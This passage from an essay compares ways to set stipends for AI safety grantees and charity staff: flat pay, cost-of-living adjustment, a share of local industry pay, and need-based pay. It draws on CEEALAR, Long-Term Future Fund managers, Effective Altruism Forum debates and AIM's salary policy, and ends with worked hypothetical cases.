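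At the exchange rate in the appeal, these last two figures come to about $17,750 and $24,100. The $504,000 budget would therefore support between 21 and 28 residents for a year, compared with 12 people paid the local market rate in the hypothetical cheaper city. The comparison overstates CEEALAR's advantage, because a resident without a stipend still needs savings or another income. It also assumes that the building is full. According to CEEALAR's *Annual Report 2023/24* (2024), average occupancy was 56% against a target of 80%, partly because money was short for some of the year. If total costs are fixed, each resident costs 43% more at 56% occupancy than at 80%. CEEALAR also has to maintain an old building. In November 2025, it was asking for £30,000 to repair a roof at risk of collapse and had about four months of funding left.

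Residents seem to value their stay at CEEALAR, which reported that they were 106% more productive than they would otherwise have been, though this figure is probably based on their own estimates. At least one group of collaborators met in Blackpool. They organised a British version of ML4Good, a series of AI safety bootcamps, and one of them later co-founded ML4Good as an organisation. Senior mentors are harder to find in a small town, and CEEALAR planned to arrange mentorship through partner organisations.

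Visas are simpler for a short stay, and most grantees come visa-free or on ordinary visitor visas. They can stay for six weeks at first and up to twelve months in total, but a standard British visitor visa usually allows only six months.

The hotel's founder had originally offered to fund people at the same low cost wherever they lived, and later recalled that basically no one had asked. Few people in the movement could live on about £6,000 a year without moving to a cheaper town or country, and few wanted to move. Yet the hotel filled its rooms on roughly the same budget per person, so the people who moved to Blackpool probably came for the company as well as the cheap rent.

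## Is it fair to pay people differently for the same work?

When a strong applicant asked for an unusually large stipend, managers at the Long-Term Future Fund disagreed about both the grant and the principle for deciding it. In the 2023 question session by Linch and colleagues, Linchuan Zhang named five competing values: expected value, fairness among grantees, equal sacrifice between the fund and the grantee, not making power dynamics worse, and respect for local norms in other fields.

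Zhang didn't match these values to pay rules, but most of the links are fairly clear. A manager who cared only about expected value would usually pay just enough to beat the applicant's next-best option, which tends to be close to the local market rate. Equal sacrifice leads to much the same rule, since giving up 30% of a local salary is arguably a similar burden in Warsaw and San Francisco. Respect for local norms means paying what people in that field and place normally earn. Fairness among grantees could support either a flat stipend or a price-adjusted one, depending on whether it means equal dollars or equal living standards.

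The power funders hold over applicants is not a clear argument for either kind of stipend. Applicants may feel unable to argue with a funder who sets each stipend case by case, so a published formula would help. Need-based pay could make this imbalance worse if applicants had to describe their debts and family troubles to a stranger who controls their income. But a generous flat stipend also makes recipients dependent on the funder. In the earlier example, the researcher in the cheaper city gets 140% of local industry pay, and may hesitate to disagree with the only funder who would pay that much.

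### Graduate students have two market rates

Zhang's example of a hard case was a graduate student in a technical field. Suppose the student could earn $180,000 in industry. The 70% heuristic gives $126,000, which is 3.4 times the $37,000 a US National Science Foundation fellow receives. That is expensive and far above academic norms.

Universities can pay students so little partly because students also get prestige and a path to a professorship. But according to Zhang, most of the fund's academic grantees didn't want to be professors and had gone to graduate school mainly because it was one of the few places with good technical mentorship close to AI safety. Paying them the fund's normal rate would still look strange and attract attention, and Zhang called it "sort of 'defecting'" on academic norms. Paying the academic rate would leave them with much less than other grantees, even if their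 work was more valuable. Zhang gave an incomplete list of considerations and didn't resolve the question.

This problem would exist even if every grantee lived in the same city. A stipend of $126,000 would pay the student several times as much as the person at the next desk, while $37,000 would be far less than an independent grantee across town gets for similar research. A local market rule doesn't settle which of those two people the funder should use as the comparison.

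### Equal dollars and unequal lives

The simplest argument for a flat stipend is that a proof or an experiment is worth the same wherever someone produces it. Grantees can also see some of the differences in pay. Bergal and colleagues listed $220,000 for Alexander Turner and $100,000 to cover half of Vanessa Kosoy's stipend for two years, with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute paying the other half. Kosoy's full stipend was therefore about $100,000 a year, less than half of Turner's. Both work on technical AI alignment, and Oliver Habryka evaluated both grants. Habryka explained Turner's figure but not Kosoy's, so an outsider can't tell whether the gap reflects location, other job offers or what each asked for.

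Animal Charity Evaluators, which has remote staff in several countries, chose to pay by seniority and length of service, regardless of location. It reasoned that staff can live anywhere, so living in San Francisco is a personal spending decision, like owning a car or travelling often. To keep total pay equal across countries, it cut British employees' wages by the amount of its compulsory pension contributions. The charity accepted that adjusting pay for location might have helped it hire in expensive cities and made its money go further.

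The usual defense of paying people differently is that the same salary buys much more in some places than in others. Gor, an analyst in Nairobi, started a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum by arguing for value-based salaries for African staff, meaning pay based on the work rather than the location. A commenter who lives in Uganda strongly disagreed, writing that a $40,000 salary might leave nothing to spare in New York but $30,000 to spare in Nairobi. These figures were rough guesses, but if they are roughly right, the same salary gives people in the two cities very different amounts of freedom.

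The commenter also doubted that staff would give the extra money away. Charity jobs were already the best paid in Uganda, and some people paid bribes to get them. Gor conceded this was debatable and suggested encouraging staff to donate, say, 10%. Gor agreed that cost of living mattered, but didn't want employers to penalize anyone for living somewhere cheap.

Another commenter proposed a blend, in which someone in San Francisco would earn more than someone in Nairobi, but less relative to local prices. Gor liked the idea. The hypothetical researcher's price-adjusted stipends were $126,000 in the expensive city and $56,700 in the cheaper one, so a blend might pay $91,350 in the cheaper city, halfway between the two. Neither side would get quite what it wants, since the researcher in the cheaper city would receive fewer dollars but could buy 61% more at local prices.

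### Wages that were unequal to begin with

A researcher in the cheaper city gets $14,700 less under the local market rule than under a price adjustment, entirely because local employers pay less. If the research is equally good, the funder is passing on an inequality between countries that has nothing to do with the researcher. An article in Quartz criticises "localized pay" for remote workers on similar grounds, as part of a system that works against people in poorer countries.

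Many people can't get the visa they would need to take the Bay Area job, so the salary they give up is already low for reasons they can't change. This makes it less convincing to defend the local market rule by saying that the funder didn't create the pay gap and that both researchers give up the same 30%.

Paying far above local wages may also be unfair to other local people if it draws workers away from jobs the community relies on. *The Charity Trap*, an essay on what it calls "brain misallocation", describes an NGO that hired away the government health worker in 39% of the villages that already had one. Villagers then became about 23% less likely to receive care from any health worker. The commenter in Uganda also worried that a $70,000 salary might attract someone who would otherwise run a business or hold public office. AI safety grants are probably too few to have this effect on any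 scale, and a machine learning researcher who leaves a software company doesn't deprive local people of an essential service like health care.

Critics of high charity pay don't necessarily want charities to pay less than local employers. One charity worker in Uganda suggested matching similar private-sector salaries and adding 20% to 30%. For the researcher in the cheaper city, that would be $72,000 to $78,000, close to the flat stipend of $84,000 and far above the 70% heuristic. Another participant in the discussion of *5 ways to better charity work in 2026* wanted charities to match the local labour market, whether that meant raising or cutting pay. This participant didn't think it worked to pay people less because they care about the cause, which was part of the reasoning behind the Long-Term Future Fund's 30% discount.

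### Is living somewhere expensive a choice?

*How we approach charity staff pay and benefits* (Freeman, 2023) describes how pay is set at Giving What We Can, a charity that encourages people to donate a share of their income. The charity adjusts half of each base salary for the local cost of living, and recalculates pay every year and after any significant move.

Nuño Sempere objected that adjusting pay for cost of living subsidises people who live in expensive places. He thought it would be simpler to pay a salary and let people spend it how they like, including on "luxury goods like rent in expensive places". Adjustment also makes jobs less attractive to nomads, who could otherwise take a good salary somewhere cheap, and weakens the whole community's incentive to gradually move somewhere cheaper.

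A commenter called Jason replied that many people had settled in expensive cities when the good jobs were there and remote work barely existed. They might since have bought a home that would cost 10% of its value to sell, married someone whose career depends on the city, or had children who don't want to leave their school. Jason didn't consider it a luxury to stay to avoid those losses. Jason was more open to flat pay for new graduates, who have fewer ties, and agreed that employers needn't pay for some of the enjoyment big cities offer. Jason thought a 50% cost-of-living adjustment might be the least wrong for most people, since it is never more than 50 percentage points from the ideal.

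Sempere answered that if employers reward ties, people will have a reason to form them. This argument seems weak, because few people marry or have children to raise their pay, and Jason noted that many such ties form before anyone joins the movement.

Freeman said that views in the charity's staff pay survey varied most on cost of living. Location can also matter to the employer. Freeman thought it was worth paying more so that staff who meet donors could live near them, and Jason suggested a full cost-of-living adjustment for any job that requires being in a particular city.

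Both debates were about employees, and some of the arguments apply differently to grantees. An employer can review pay every year, but a grant is usually a fixed sum for a fixed period. Few people would sell a home or move their children for six months of funding, so it is harder to call a grantee's location a choice. But funders rarely need an independent researcher to live in a particular city, so the clearest reason for a full adjustment rarely applies.

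Pay should be fair to donors as well. Jason argued that a charity should never pay more than the private sector would for comparable work, because the worker then becomes a beneficiary of the charity. The flat stipend breaks that rule in the cheaper city, where it exceeds the industry salary by $24,000. Another commenter didn't mind how much a charity paid as long as it got results.

### Fair rules can work unfairly

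People differ in how much they are willing to ask for, and the Long-Term Future Fund was unlikely to increase a modest request. *Public service announcement*, a 2026 post from the charity incubator AIM, gives some evidence of how this happens. In an April survey, AIM's staff tended to say they weren't comfortable asking for a salary that met their needs, and 47% relied on a partner, family or friends to make their finances work. AIM concluded that low, flat pay had favoured people with savings, family money or a higher-earning partner.

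AIM now asks staff to work out what they need on a private budget form and then name a salary, which in London can be between £40,000 and £90,000. It doesn't negotiate or question anyone's lifestyle. Requests were well below the maximum, and the average salary rose by about £10,000. Outsiders had predicted that everyone would ask for the maximum. AIM warns that its current staff aren't representative, since people with higher needs were less likely to join under the old policy.

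Animal Charity Evaluators rejected need-based pay because the line between a need and a want is subjective, and because arguing about it favours confident negotiators and native English speakers. AIM avoids the argument by trusting people to say what they need. A fund that receives hundreds of applications from strangers would find it harder to extend that trust. However, AIM also uses the approach for participants in its training programme, who can choose a stipend of $2,000 to $5,000 a month, or more if their needs are high.

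Under location-based rules, applicants who misstate where they will live gain at the expense of honest ones, and someone who spends the year in four countries could truthfully give several answers. Price indices are also crude, since even a single-city index assigns the same cost of living to a tenant with an old, cheap lease and someone who arrived last month.

Price adjustment is unfair in a subtler way when researchers save money or send it to relatives. Suppose two researchers on price-adjusted stipends each send 20% to relatives in the same village. The one in the Bay Area sends $25,200 and the one in the cheaper city sends $11,340. To treat them equally, a funder could adjust only the 80% they spend locally, which would raise the stipend in the cheaper city from $56,700 to $70,560. By the same logic, Giving What We Can's 50% adjustment suits someone who spends half their salary at local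 prices.

### Two test cases

The first case is a parent who can't leave London because of a custody arrangement. In this example, London prices are 90% of the Bay Area's, similar industry work pays $110,000, and the family needs $95,000 a year before tax. The second case is a researcher who moves from the Bay Area to the cheaper city halfway through a one-year grant. The table shows the stipend under each rule, assuming the funder recalculates it after the move.

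| Rule (hypothetical amounts) | Parent in London, per year | Researcher who moves, per month before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | $84,000 | $7,000 / $7,000 |
| Cost-of-living-adjusted | $113,400 | $10,500 / $4,725 |
| 70% of local industry pay | $77,000 | $10,500 / $3,500 |
| Need-based | $95,000 | Depends on the researcher's budget |

The parent does worst under the local market rule, which leaves the family $18,000 short because wages in London are further below Bay Area levels than prices are. The flat stipend leaves the family $11,000 short. Price adjustment more than covers the family's costs, but it would pay the same $113,400 to a childless neighbour who needs only $60,000. Need-based pay would support both households for $155,000 instead of $226,800, provided the funder could trust what they said about their needs.

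The flat rule is the easiest to apply to the researcher who moves, because the stipend stays the same. Under the other two formulas, recalculation cuts monthly pay by 55% or 67%. Animal Charity Evaluators thought it made no sense to cut someone's wages drastically for moving, and a researcher facing such a cut would have good reason not to mention the move. But if the funder doesn't recalculate the price-adjusted stipend, the researcher receives $34,650 more over the second six months than a colleague who lived in the cheaper city the whole time.

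When a grantee moves during a grant, the funder could keep the stipend fixed until the grant ends and base the next one on the new location. That protects people who have already signed a lease or paid for the move, and limits how long the stipend doesn't match local costs. To be fair, the funder would have to apply the same rule to someone who moves from the cheaper city to the Bay Area, where their stipend would buy less than half as much. Grantees can also correct an overpayment by returning money. Zhang said that the Long-Term Future Fund allowed this when people's plans changed, and that some did it.
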